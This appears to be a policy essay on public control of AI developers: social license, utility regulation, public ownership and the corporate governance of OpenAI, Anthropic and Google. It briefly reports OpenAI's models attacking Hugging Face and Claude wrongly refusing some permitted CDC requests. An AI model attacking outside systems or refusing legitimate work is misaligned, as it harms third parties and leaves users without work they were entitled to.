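More Americans are using chatbots, according to the Pew Research Center. Most adults under 30 say they use them, although this age group is as likely to say chatbots hurt their creativity as help it. A developer could argue that use is better evidence of acceptance than a survey, because people can tell a pollster they are worried without giving anything up, while people who seriously objected would stop using the product.

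But people may keep using a product even if they would all prefer that nobody used it. Suppose 100 million people each get $20 of benefit a month from chatbots, which impose $10 billion a month in costs, spread evenly over 300 million people, including the users. Each user gains $20 and bears about $33 of the cost, so the users would be better off if everyone stopped. A user who stops alone gives up $20 and still bears almost all of the $33. She will probably keep using chatbots, like a student who thinks they are ruining her course but doesn't want to fall behind her classmates.

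Heavy use shows that many people find chatbots worth the price, but not that they approve of how a developer tests its models. It also doesn't measure the views of people who don't use AI but would still suffer in an accident.

### Who can say yes

In the late 1990s, managers at MacMillan Bloedel, a Canadian forestry company, looked for a definition of social license, found none, and defined it themselves as meeting social expectations beyond the law. The definition is still unsettled. Unlike a social license, a legal permit has a text and a date, and somebody can appeal against it. Vanclay defends the concept of social license as a metaphor but thinks it should not be measured. On his account, companies can't simply declare that they hold a license. Open protest shows that a company lacks one, but silence doesn't show that it has one, so nobody can prove that a company holds a license.

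Protest can also be a misleading measure of public opinion. The Conference Board reports that X, while investigating suspected Chinese influence operations, found some anti-data-center accounts in a bot farm. This is a reason for caution about online outrage, but bots hardly explain the residents who attend council meetings.

The vagueness of the concept makes it useful to publicists. In November 1996 a columnist in the *Investors Chronicle* mocked United Utilities, a British company that had adopted the new language of licenses amid repeated public disputes, and noted its unusually long list of PR advisers. Some of the pulp mills tried to buy off objections to their emissions with better drinking water, or ran publicity campaigns in local schools. Nadella at least acknowledges that publicity is not enough. Windows Central's *Satya Nadella says AI should benefit everyone* quotes him as saying,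 "No amount of just narrative is going to do it." Promises deserve more credit when they cost money and outsiders can check them. Microsoft's electricity pledge is expensive, and state regulators who review utilities' prices could check at least part of it.

I think the most serious objection concerns who gives the acceptance. In *Data Centres Need a Social License to Operate*, Verhulst and Chwalisz (2026) worry that a poor rural county may bear the costs of a data center while people in distant cities enjoy the benefits. Dangerous models reverse this problem, because the county collects the taxes while people everywhere share the risk of an accident. A county that welcomes a data center hasn't accepted that risk on anyone else's behalf. Acceptance is also easier to get in poor places. Gunningham and colleagues note that a stench that affluent towns detest may be "the smell of money" where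 jobs are scarce.

Verhulst and Chwalisz propose citizens' assemblies as part of the answer. In an assembly, residents, usually chosen by lot to resemble the wider population, hear from experts and interested parties, discuss the question, and make recommendations. Public hearings, by contrast, tend to favour the loudest voices and often take place after officials have effectively decided. Verhulst's organisation, The GovLab, convened an assembly with libraries in New York City on whether public bodies should reuse people's data during the Covid-19 pandemic. He and Chwalisz take this assembly as evidence that ordinary residents can handle technically difficult questions if they have time and good information.

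An assembly would answer several of the objections. It produces a written decision on a known date, and a national assembly could speak for more people than a data center's neighbors can. But someone has to act on that decision. Ireland's assembly on abortion mattered because the government then held a referendum in 2018. If a developer convened its own assembly and could ignore it, critics could fairly call that public relations. Assemblies are also slow, often meeting over several months, while a developer may have only weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. They would be better at setting standing rules, such as the minimum time for outside testing, than at judging each release.

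### Giving refusal some force

The usual remedy for a missing social license is consultation. The pulp mill cases suggest that it works when the law strengthens informal pressure by giving people information or a right to object. In New Zealand, the Resource Management Act gave individuals the right to challenge changes to a mill's permit. One mill received 169 submissions in 1994 and 1995, and 32 people spoke at the hearings. Managers had a strong reason to listen because objectors could delay a project for years. British Columbia published a list of mills with recurring environmental problems, which one company considered "a pretty effective tool".

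In a community benefit agreement, local groups contract to support a project, or at least not to oppose it, and in return the company promises such things as jobs for residents, limits on noise or money for schools. If the company breaks its promises, the groups can sue because they have a contract with it, which the wider public lacks. But the people who sign may not represent their neighbors. A town also loses much of its bargaining power once it approves the project, so the agreement needs penalties large enough to deter the company from breaking its promises years later.

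A moratorium can create time to negotiate such agreements. The Conference Board finds that many supporters of a pause don't oppose data centers in the long run but want time to weigh the tradeoffs and get a better deal. Training or releasing a model has no equivalent, because there is no permit to withhold. A legislature could require a permit and give the public a right to object before a regulator granted it. Hearings would slow down harmless releases along with dangerous ones, and some evidence about a model's abilities would be too sensitive to discuss in public. But objectors would have a decision to contest before the release, as the mills' neighbors did in New Zealand.

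## Public utility regulation and public ownership

A legislature that required a permit for releasing a model could also impose duties that last as long as the company stays in business. American legislatures have long imposed such duties on railroads, telephone companies and power companies. This is called public utility regulation, and it requires private providers of essential services to, for example, serve all customers on fair terms. A power company owes these duties to every household in its area, but it isn't the households' agent, because it works for its owners, who keep whatever profit the rules allow.

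### Businesses affected with a public interest

The leading American case concerns Chicago's grain elevators, tall warehouses that stored grain on its way east. In the early 1870s much of the Midwest's harvest passed through fourteen of them. Nine firms controlled these elevators and agreed on prices every year. Illinois capped those prices in 1871, and a court later fined Ira Munn and George Scott $100 for running an elevator without the license the new law required.

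The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). Chief Justice Morrison Waite borrowed from Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge, the idea that a private business can become "affected with a public interest". Waite reasoned that people who use their property for such a business in effect grant the public an interest in it, and can withdraw the grant only by ending that use.

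Munn and Scott had promised nothing, although the word "grant" suggests a promise. The Court inferred their consent from their staying in business. A developer can turn down Ball's certification scheme and go on selling models, whereas Munn could escape the price cap only by closing his elevator. Even so, the cap didn't make him the farmers' agent, because Illinois limited what he could charge but otherwise left him free to put his own interests first.

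In the 1920s the Supreme Court treated businesses "affected with a public interest" as a closed list, and struck down price controls on theater tickets, employment agency fees and gasoline. It abandoned the list in *Nebbia v. New York* (1934). New York had set a minimum price for milk, and a Rochester grocer, Leo Nebbia, had sold it for less. The Court upheld his conviction and said that a state may regulate prices in any industry if it has a good reason and doesn't act arbitrarily. So a legislature no longer has to show that AI is a utility before it controls prices or terms of service. Owners could still complain that a price was so low that it confiscated their property, and AI developers might raise free-speech objections that a grain warehouse could not.

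### Which layers of AI qualify

Sam Altman has said he foresees a time when "intelligence is a utility like electricity or water". In *AI as a Public Utility*, Sitaraman (2026), a law professor at Vanderbilt, examines what this would mean in law. American legislatures have applied utility principles to businesses as different as banks, slaughterhouses and horseshoeing blacksmiths, so Sitaraman identifies three features that utilities commonly share rather than a strict checklist.

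Utilities tend to be means to other ends, as a railroad is to a farmer. They tend to sell services, such as train journeys, which are harder to resell than goods, so a customer who pays less can't easily supply one who is overcharged. Competition is usually limited, because one or a few firms can serve everyone most cheaply, the service becomes more valuable as more people join, customers find it too expensive to switch, or providers have to connect with one another, as postal services do.

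*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. The three features fit some layers much better than others.

| Layer | Means to other ends? | Service or good? | Limits on competition | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes | Good | Very few designers and factories | Partial |
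| Cloud computing | Yes | Service | Three dominant firms, costly switching | Strong |
| Models | Often | Service if rented, closer to a good if downloaded | High training costs, but several close rivals | Mixed |
| Applications | Less often | Service | Few, except where users are locked in | Weak |

The case for public utility regulation is strongest for cloud computing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the market, and their customers build systems around one provider's software, which makes those systems expensive to move. In *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility*, Nie, Skeadas and colleagues (2025) point out that Americans already depend on the cloud to file taxes, book doctors' appointments and do their banking. Chips are as necessary as the cloud and their market is as concentrated, but the case is weaker because buyers can move and resell them.

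Applications are the weakest candidates because new ones appear all the time. An assistant that had managed someone's email and purchases for years might be an exception, since a replacement would have to learn everything again.

A company can also operate in several layers at once. Google designs its own AI chips, rents out computing power, trains the Gemini models and builds them into its search engine, as Ramzanali (2025) describes. Anthropic mainly makes models and applications. A rule for cloud providers would therefore bind Google directly but would mostly protect Anthropic as a customer.

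### What a regulator could require

Suppose a cloud company spends $2 to provide an hour of computing, charges other companies $5 for it, and also runs its own model business. A developer that rents this computing and spends another $1 an hour on everything else has to earn at least $6 an hour to cover its costs. If the cloud company spends $1.50 an hour on everything else, it is the less efficient developer, but its total cost is only $3.50, so it can win customers by selling the same service for $5.50.

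American antitrust law offers little help against such a squeeze. Narechania and Sitaraman describe a case in which internet providers complained that AT&T charged them high wholesale prices while selling its own retail service cheaply. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because AT&T had no duty to deal with them at all. Antitrust cases also take years and come after the damage is done, so Narechania and Sitaraman want rules that apply in advance.

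Structural separation would forbid a cloud company from owning a business that develops AI models. Congress took this approach in the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred railroads from carrying most goods produced by companies in which they had a stake. Separation is drastic, but a regulator can enforce it by checking which businesses a company is in.

A nondiscrimination rule would let the cloud company keep its model business but require it to charge that business the same $5 as everyone else. The rule usually comes with a duty to accept all customers and publish prices. Nondiscrimination is harder to enforce, because a payment from one division to another is only an entry in the company's books. The model division could pay its $5, sell at $5.50 and report a loss of $1 an hour, while the company as a whole made $2 an hour.

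Interoperability rules make it easier for customers to leave a company. American telephone companies, for example, had to let departing customers keep their numbers. The equivalent for AI might be a standard way for software to send requests to any company's model, so that an app built on OpenAI's model could switch to Google's without a rewrite.

These tools protect businesses and consumers from a powerful supplier, whereas licensing could protect outsiders. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest in passing that the law could require a license for everyone who uses a cloud service or a model, which would restrict use to people with training. They concede that this might also keep out new competitors. Such a license would be absurd for a homework chatbot, but a laboratory might reasonably need one to use a model with advanced skills in virology.

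### Setting the price

A regulator may also decide how much a company can charge. The traditional method adds up the company's costs and allows a fair return on its investment. If $O$ is operating cost, $D$ is depreciation (the yearly loss in value of buildings and equipment), $B$ is the value of the company's assets and $r$ is the permitted rate of return, the company may collect

$$R = O + D + rB.$$

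If an AI company has operating costs of $20 billion, depreciation of $10 billion and $50 billion of assets, and is permitted a 10% return on those assets, it may collect $20 billion + $10 billion + $5 billion = $35 billion a year. The regulator then sets prices that should bring in that amount.

If investors would accept an 8% return, each further $10 billion of data centers would earn the owners $1 billion a year but cost only $0.8 billion a year to finance. The rule therefore rewards building, because the owners gain $0.2 billion a year for as long as those assets keep their value on the books. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described this problem in 1962, and it is named after them.

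The Averch-Johnson effect can make a company choose a more expensive option. Suppose it could rent extra computing power for $2.5 billion a year or build $10 billion of data centers that lose $2 billion of their value in the first year. With capital costing 8% a year, building would cost $2.8 billion that year. The company would still prefer to build, because rent counts as an operating cost and earns its owners nothing. Customers would pay $3 billion instead of $2.5 billion. Economists disagree about how often real utilities behave this way, and a regulator can refuse to count wasteful projects. But a rule that encouraged AI companies to build more data centers would conflict with the public's existing efforts to stop them.

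Rate regulation might also affect safety, though its supporters seldom discuss this. If the regulator accepts safety testing as a legitimate operating cost, customers pay for it instead of the owners, which weakens one motive for cutting tests. But regulators usually reset prices only every few years, so a company that saves $200 million a year on testing keeps the money until the next review. Some regulators set a fixed price ceiling instead, which avoids the Averch-Johnson effect but gives the company even longer to profit from cutting costs, including safety spending.

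It is also unclear what unit the regulator would price. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same from year to year, but a model's answer may be much better than last year's or take ten times as much computing. A price per word of output would reward developers for longer answers.

### Is a frontier model a natural monopoly?

Rate regulation makes most sense for a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. The usual example is water supply, because competing companies would each have to lay their own pipes.

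AI models share some of the economics of public utilities. Suppose developing a frontier model costs $10 billion a year and answering every customer's requests costs another $20 billion, however many firms share the work. On cost alone, the market would be a natural monopoly, because one firm could serve it for $30 billion a year, while four firms, each developing its own model, would spend $60 billion.

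Yet OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell models of similar ability, and other companies offer open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If customers will pay $100 billion in total, four firms can cover their costs even though each pays to develop its own model. If the cost of developing a model rose to $30 billion, three firms would need $110 billion in total, so only two could survive. The present number of rivals therefore doesn't prove that the market will stay competitive. Some of the duplicated spending is useful, because rivals try different methods and customers benefit when one works.

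Open-weight models limit what a developer can charge for any ability that a free model also has. Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that this is enough. Whoever runs a downloaded model still needs chips and probably a cloud provider, and the largest providers sell competing models. A big company can also build products on what others give away, as Amazon did in 2019 when it launched a database service based on MongoDB, an open-source product, competing with its developers. These are good arguments for regulating the cloud but weaker ones for fixing the price of models.

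Making the model market more competitive could also reduce safety. Separation, equal access and interoperability all help new firms enter the market, which would make an agreement to slow down harder to reach and monitor. Traditional utility law could instead limit competition. Many states give a power company exclusive rights in its territory and require it to show that the public needs a new plant before building it. Sitaraman lists preventing destructive competition as one of the goals. A developer with a protected market would have no domestic rival to race. But its customers would have no alternative supplier, and the regulator would have no similar company to compare it with.

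### Access to what?

A supplier can treat every customer fairly and still sell something harmful. Cohen argues in *Public Utility for What?* that the utility model is "highly attuned to questions about access" but much less so to how a system works and what goes into it. A power company that burns coal and one that uses wind turbines may both serve every household at the same fair price. American law controls the smoke from the coal mainly through environmental statutes such as the Clean Air Act, and leaves prices to utility commissions.

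Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown, is mainly concerned with the data that developers use for training. Much of it comes from online platforms that companies designed to capture attention and record behavior. Cohen blames this material for AI models presenting fiction as fact and sometimes producing antisocial content. Giving more companies equal access to the same data would spread these failings.

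The objection also applies to testing. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, nobody was complaining about prices or a refusal to serve, so a regulator that checked only those things would have had no reason to look inside the company. Nuclear power regulation suggests that a separate safety regulator is missing. State commissions may decide what customers pay for a plant's electricity, but a federal agency decides whether the plant is safe to run and employs inspectors who work on site.

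Defenders of the utility model can reply that they never meant it to address every problem. Narechania and Sitaraman present market rules as a complement to rules about bias, privacy and other harms, and point out that a monopolist has little reason to improve a product. Cohen accepts that wider access to computing power is a good idea. They disagree mostly about priorities. The utility toolkit is a good place to start for somebody worried about high prices, but somebody worried about an accident would mostly need other tools.

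Cohen also warns that regulation can protect the wrong companies. Some of the loudest opponents of cleaner energy have been firms that benefited from rules designed to secure cheap fuel. An AI company with guaranteed returns on its data centers might fight just as hard against a training method that didn't need them.

### The duty to serve and the right to refuse

A utility normally has to accept every customer who pays, but safety may require an AI developer to turn some customers away. The two principles can coexist up to a point, since a railroad that must carry everyone's freight may still refuse a badly packed crate of explosives. If AI developers were regulated as utilities, somebody would have to decide which uses of AI are too dangerous to serve.

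The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over that decision in 2026, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts in detail. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the mass surveillance AI would make possible.

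On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he threatened either to declare it a supply chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. The supply chain label is intended for suppliers that might endanger national security, for instance through sabotage. Invoking the Act comes closest to imposing a utility's duty to serve. When Anthropic refused, the government chose the supply chain label, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products.

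The courts have split. On 27 August the district court ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. It added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. But the Pentagon had also acted under a second statute, and Anthropic had to challenge that action in a different court. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion of Claude by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels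 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to do so because it had reversed similar rulings before.

Neither decision requires Anthropic to serve the Pentagon. Under the appeals court's ruling, though, a developer that refuses can lose much more than one contract. The Pentagon canceled its agreements with Anthropic and forbade other contractors to use the company as a subcontractor. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic warns in its petition that companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If the penalty is large enough, the effect resembles a duty to serve, without the published terms and guaranteed return that a utility gets in exchange.

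The case also shows that it is awkward to treat the public as Anthropic's principal. Anthropic disobeyed its principal if the Pentagon speaks for the public, but Congress and the courts speak for the public too, and one court found that the officials giving the instructions had broken the law. Anyone who thinks the public should control AI developers still has to say which branch of government should give the instructions.

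A legislature could write a duty to serve that still lets a developer prohibit a use, as long as it does not single out a customer and publishes its prohibitions in advance. Anthropic would probably have passed that test, since its rules for the Pentagon were already looser than its commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. A regulator could also hear complaints that a developer is too cautious. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

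A duty to provide a model for every lawful use would let legislators decide which uses to allow. That is more democratic than leaving the decision to a company, if legislators have considered the use in question. But a use may be lawful only because nobody foresaw the technology and so nobody has banned that use yet.

### Public options and user-owned companies

Governments can also offer a public option, a service they provide themselves that people can choose instead of a private one, as students can choose a state university. Narechania and Sitaraman favor a public cloud that would rent computing power to researchers and small companies. They cite a supercomputer that Japan was planning for its AI firms. They warn that a program that only pays for time on Amazon's or Microsoft's computers would strengthen the companies it was supposed to compete with.

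A public laboratory that trained its own models could help regulators deal with hidden information. Suppose private developers say that thorough testing takes three months and costs $300 million. If a public laboratory does the same tests in six weeks for $100 million and publishes the results, regulators will know that the private estimate was too high. The comparison is fair only if the public laboratory's models are close enough to the frontier, which would be very expensive. The laboratory would also add another competitor, although it would be under less pressure to move quickly.

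In a cooperative, the users own the company. Electricity cooperatives supply much of the rural United States, and Narechania and Sitaraman imagine a cooperative that governs a foundation model (a general-purpose model on which others build applications). Its members would be principals in the ordinary sense, with votes and a share of any surplus, but non-members would be as exposed to an accident as they are now.

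### Public shares and nationalization

Proposals for public ownership became more ambitious in 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a $7 trillion AI sovereign wealth fund and wants the government to acquire shares in AI companies (Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, 2026, *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation*). In May the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett argued for nationalizing parts of the industry. Khanna (2026), responding in the Straits Times with *Who should own AI?*, prefers the state to act as a referee and set up protected settings for testing new tools.

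Owning shares in a developer earns the public money, but gives it control over the developer's decisions only if the shares carry enough votes. Suppose delaying a model would cost its developer $5 billion and spare the public $8 billion in expected harm. Private owners who would never have to pay for that harm will release the model now. If the government owns 20% of the company, a delay costs taxpayers $1 billion and is worthwhile for the public, but the other shareholders can outvote the government. If the government owns the whole company, it bears the full $5 billion cost but should still delay the model, because the expected harm avoided is greater.

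Full public ownership gives the profit to the same public that bears the harm, without requiring a court to assign liability or a tax on risk. It also meets the conditions that the public's present relation to developers does not, because a government that owned an AI company could appoint its directors, tell them what to build, pay them and dismiss them. In the United States, nationalizing a company would normally take an act of Congress, since the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills on his own authority in 1952. The existing owners would also be entitled to compensation.

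The public would then be a principal in the ordinary sense, with the usual problem of relying on officials whose interests differ from its own. In the example, suppose only a quarter of the expected harm would occur before the responsible minister left office. A minister who cared only about that period would weigh $2 billion of harm against $5 billion of lost revenue, and release the model. A more farsighted minister might make the same choice if half the harm would fall on foreigners, who don't vote.

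The record of public ownership gives this worry some support. In 2016 the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private facilities under American clean-air and drinking-water laws, and found that the public ones broke the rules more often and were less likely to be punished. One explanation is that regulators find it hard to fine another part of government, particularly when taxpayers will pay the fine. Khanna's referee would face the same difficulty if the state also owned one of the AI developers. Victims might also struggle to sue, because people generally can't sue the federal government over officials' policy judgments, and a decision about how long to test a model could count as one.

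Hidden action might get worse under public ownership, since a government can classify information that a company could only keep confidential. In December 1949 the operators of Hanford, a plutonium plant owned by the US government, deliberately released radioactive iodine over Washington State as part of a secret military experiment. The people living downwind owned the plant in the sense that all Americans did, and they could vote out the politicians responsible for it, but they didn't learn about the release until 1986.

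## What the directors of AI companies owe, and to whom

The United States has not nationalized its AI developers, so company law determines whom their directors must serve. Critics who see the public as an outsider often assume that directors owe fiduciary duties to shareholders and therefore owe the public nothing. This is right for Google, needs qualifying for Anthropic, and is wrong for one of OpenAI's two boards.

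Delaware law governs OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet's *Certificate of Incorporation* (2022) places it under the state's general corporation law. OpenAI and Anthropic are less common kinds of Delaware company.

### How much profit the law demands

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation owe duties of care and loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders. In July 2026 the state's Court of Chancery, which specializes in company disputes, wrote that they must perform these duties "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization" (quoted in Gadinis 2026, *Berkeley Law professor*).

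In practice, directors do not have to take the most profitable option every time, because the business judgment rule stops courts from second-guessing decisions that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. In the 1960s a shareholder in the Chicago Cubs sued because the team's president, Philip Wrigley, refused to install lights for night games, which every other major league team played. Wrigley allegedly thought that baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would spoil the neighborhood. An Illinois court dismissed the case in 1968, pointing out that a declining neighborhood might hurt the team as well.

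Suppose six more weeks of testing would cost Google $1 billion in sales and save it $500 million in expected lawsuit costs. On those figures, the shareholders would lose a net $500 million. The directors could answer that a reputation for caution attracts customers and staff, and a court would not recalculate the costs and benefits.

Directors would be in more trouble if they wrote in the minutes that the delay would never pay and that they chose it only to benefit people outside the company. The men who controlled craigslist, the classified-ads site, came close to saying this in a dispute with eBay, a minority shareholder. In 2010 a Delaware judge struck down one of their defenses against eBay because directors of a for-profit company can't openly adopt a policy of not maximizing its value for stockholders. Courts therefore judge the reasons directors give much more strictly than the decisions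 they make.

Ordinary company law also requires directors to give some attention to safety. In 2015 contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell, a Texas company, killed three people. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors, who had allegedly made no effort to set up a system for monitoring food safety. An AI developer's board that never asked about dangerous abilities in its models might face a similar claim. But the directors in such a case would owe any damages to the company, and people harmed would have to bring their own lawsuits.

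### What a public benefit corporation adds

Delaware has allowed public benefit corporations since 2013, and nearly two dozen now trade on public markets or plan to, according to Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*. Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are both public benefit corporations. The rules for this corporate form take up only a few sections of the state's corporation law.

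Section 365(a) requires directors to balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people affected, and the company's stated public benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public benefit as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. The statute sets no weights for the three, so two boards could balance them very differently and both comply.

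Section 365(b) matters most to the dispute over agency. It provides that these provisions give a director no duty "to any person" on account of that person's interest in the public benefit, or because the company's conduct affects her. Directors must weigh the interests of a woman whom an AI model might injure, but they don't owe that duty to her. Similarly, a dog-walker has to consider what is good for the dog, but he owes that duty to the owner, and only the owner can sue him.

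The same section also protects directors from the stockholders. A balancing decision satisfies their duties if it is informed and disinterested, and if at least one person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Under section 365(c), a director with no conflict of interest who fails to strike a proper balance has not acted disloyally or in bad faith, unless the charter provides otherwise. Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for mere carelessness, so a director who balances badly will rarely have to pay.

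Directors must report to stockholders at least every two years on how they have promoted the public benefit. The statute doesn't require them to show the report to anyone else.

The first court test came in July 2026 in *Drakes Landing*, the case that Gadinis quotes. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was short of cash in early 2025, and an investor challenged a financing deal that its board had approved. Directors of an ordinary company must generally seek the best price when they sell control of it. The court held that PBC directors don't have to, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026) explains. The board of an AI developer that is a PBC could therefore accept a $90 billion bid from a careful rival even if a careless one offered $100 billion.

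According to Reed Smith's *Decision of first impression*, the judge suggested that courts might examine such sales more closely than everyday decisions, but dismissed every claim under section 365(b) without saying what the closer examination would involve. The case shows that the statute protects directors from an investor who objects to a deal. The case is less informative about an investor who thinks the board has neglected the mission, though the same section would protect the directors there too.

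*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the Harvard Law Review chapter on OpenAI and Anthropic, notes that some scholars consider the PBC form nearly redundant, since the business judgment rule already lets ordinary directors take outsiders into account. But this understates the value of candor, because a PBC's board can write in its minutes that it delayed a model to protect outsiders, without inventing a commercial reason. The statute is still much better at permitting such caution than at compelling it.

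### The price of a lawsuit

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own together at least 2% of the company's shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

Once a large AI developer goes public, a plaintiff needs far less money in shares to sue. Just before Anthropic's share sale, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, gave the company's expected value as $1.5 trillion, so the 2% stake needed to sue would have been worth $30 billion. Now that the shares trade publicly, a plaintiff needs about 24,000 of them, worth about $2 million at the offer price of $83. OpenAI has not gone public. Its nonprofit's 26% stake is worth close to $200 billion, which implies that a 2% stake would cost about $15 billion.

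A charity that worried about AI safety could therefore buy shares in Anthropic to gain the right to sue over how its directors balance competing interests, though this is an unusual way for the public to gain a voice. The case would still be hard to win. A shareholder who sues on a company's behalf must normally have owned shares when the wrong occurred, and must either ask the board to act first or show that asking would be futile. The charity would also have to find out about the decision and persuade a judge that no sensible person could have made it.

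### OpenAI's two boards

The board of the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI's public benefit corporation. The Foundation has no shareholders, and according to the Harvard chapter, directors of a nonprofit owe their duties to its charitable purposes. The critics' premise therefore fails for the Foundation's board.

The business's own directors have a stricter duty than the PBC statute imposes. When they decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain considers this the most important of the 20 concessions that the two attorneys general obtained in 2025. If a stockholder challenged such a decision, a court might have to reconcile the concession with a statute that requires directors to balance those interests with others.

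The Foundation's safety committee can stop a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). If the committee does not intervene, Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release the model, after hearing from an internal advisory group.

The two boards are barely separate. Under the terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Foundation had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors did not sit on the business's board. In October 2026, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sat on both boards, leaving exactly the two required. One of those two, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, attends the business's board as a non-voting observer. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors with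 both roles "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

OpenAI is unusual because public officials can enforce part of the arrangement. According to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, members of the nonprofit's board must check in with the attorneys general twice a year, and senior people from the business must do so every quarter. The attorneys general also reserved the right to go to court if a dispute arises. As elected officials, they may have other priorities, but they don't need to own $15 billion of stock to sue.

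### Anthropic after its share sale

Anthropic has no charity above it and has made no comparable agreement with an attorney general over its structure. Its main safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, under the final prospectus, the trust elects four of the seven directors. The founders hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, enough to decide the other three seats. The Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry the remaining 49.9%.

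The trust's four-to-three majority is less secure than it looks. According to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays a TechCrunch report, one of the trust's four seats has a special rule. If the trust nominates that director, or removes him without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse its approval and pass the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The trust and the founders can each fill three seats without anyone else's approval, but the employees may decide who fills the seventh. KSL reports that Daniela Amodei, a founder and Anthropic's president, sits on the committee. Mowshowitz likewise concludes that the founders and the employees can together overrule the trust.

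The trustees, who choose their own successors, include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. In October one of the trust's four board seats was empty, leaving three directors in its seats and three in the others. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties.

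The trustees can't stop a release themselves. Under the prospectus, they have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for managers to defer to the board over releasing a dangerous model. Trustees who objected to a release would have to persuade or replace their directors, who would then have to overrule the managers. This could easily take longer than the few weeks before a release.

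The trust may gain influence over time. Its share never expires, but the Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have been left in their joint company for 90 days, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, so other shareholders could not replace the whole board at one meeting.

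Before the share sale, a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could abolish the trust and remove its directors. The full terms were not public. An earlier charter, which AI Lab Watch examined in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, included one way to do this, which required 85% of the general shareholder vote. If a threshold like that still applied and the Class F share counted toward it, outside investors could no longer abolish the trust without the founders, because all the Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of the vote. The founders would need another 34.9 points, or about 70% of the Class A votes, to abolish it themselves.

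Google has no equivalent of the trust or the Foundation. Its DeepMind laboratory spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The Foundation, whose board picks its own members | The trust (four) and the founders' share (three) | Alphabet's shareholders, some with extra votes |
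| What the directors must weigh | The mission alone on safety and security, otherwise the PBC balance | The PBC balance | The stockholders' interests |
| Who can overrule managers on a release | The Foundation's safety committee, or the board | The board | Alphabet's board |
| Who can sue over a neglected mission | Two attorneys general, or holders of 2% of the PBC's shares | Holders of $2 million in shares | Nobody, as the law gives it no public mission |

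### Guardians who defeat their own mission

People usually worry that these boards and trustees will give in to investors. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, worry that they might also do too much for the mission. They study companies that raise money from profit-seeking investors and let self-appointed "mission guardians" decide how much profit to sacrifice. The only three they know of are OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

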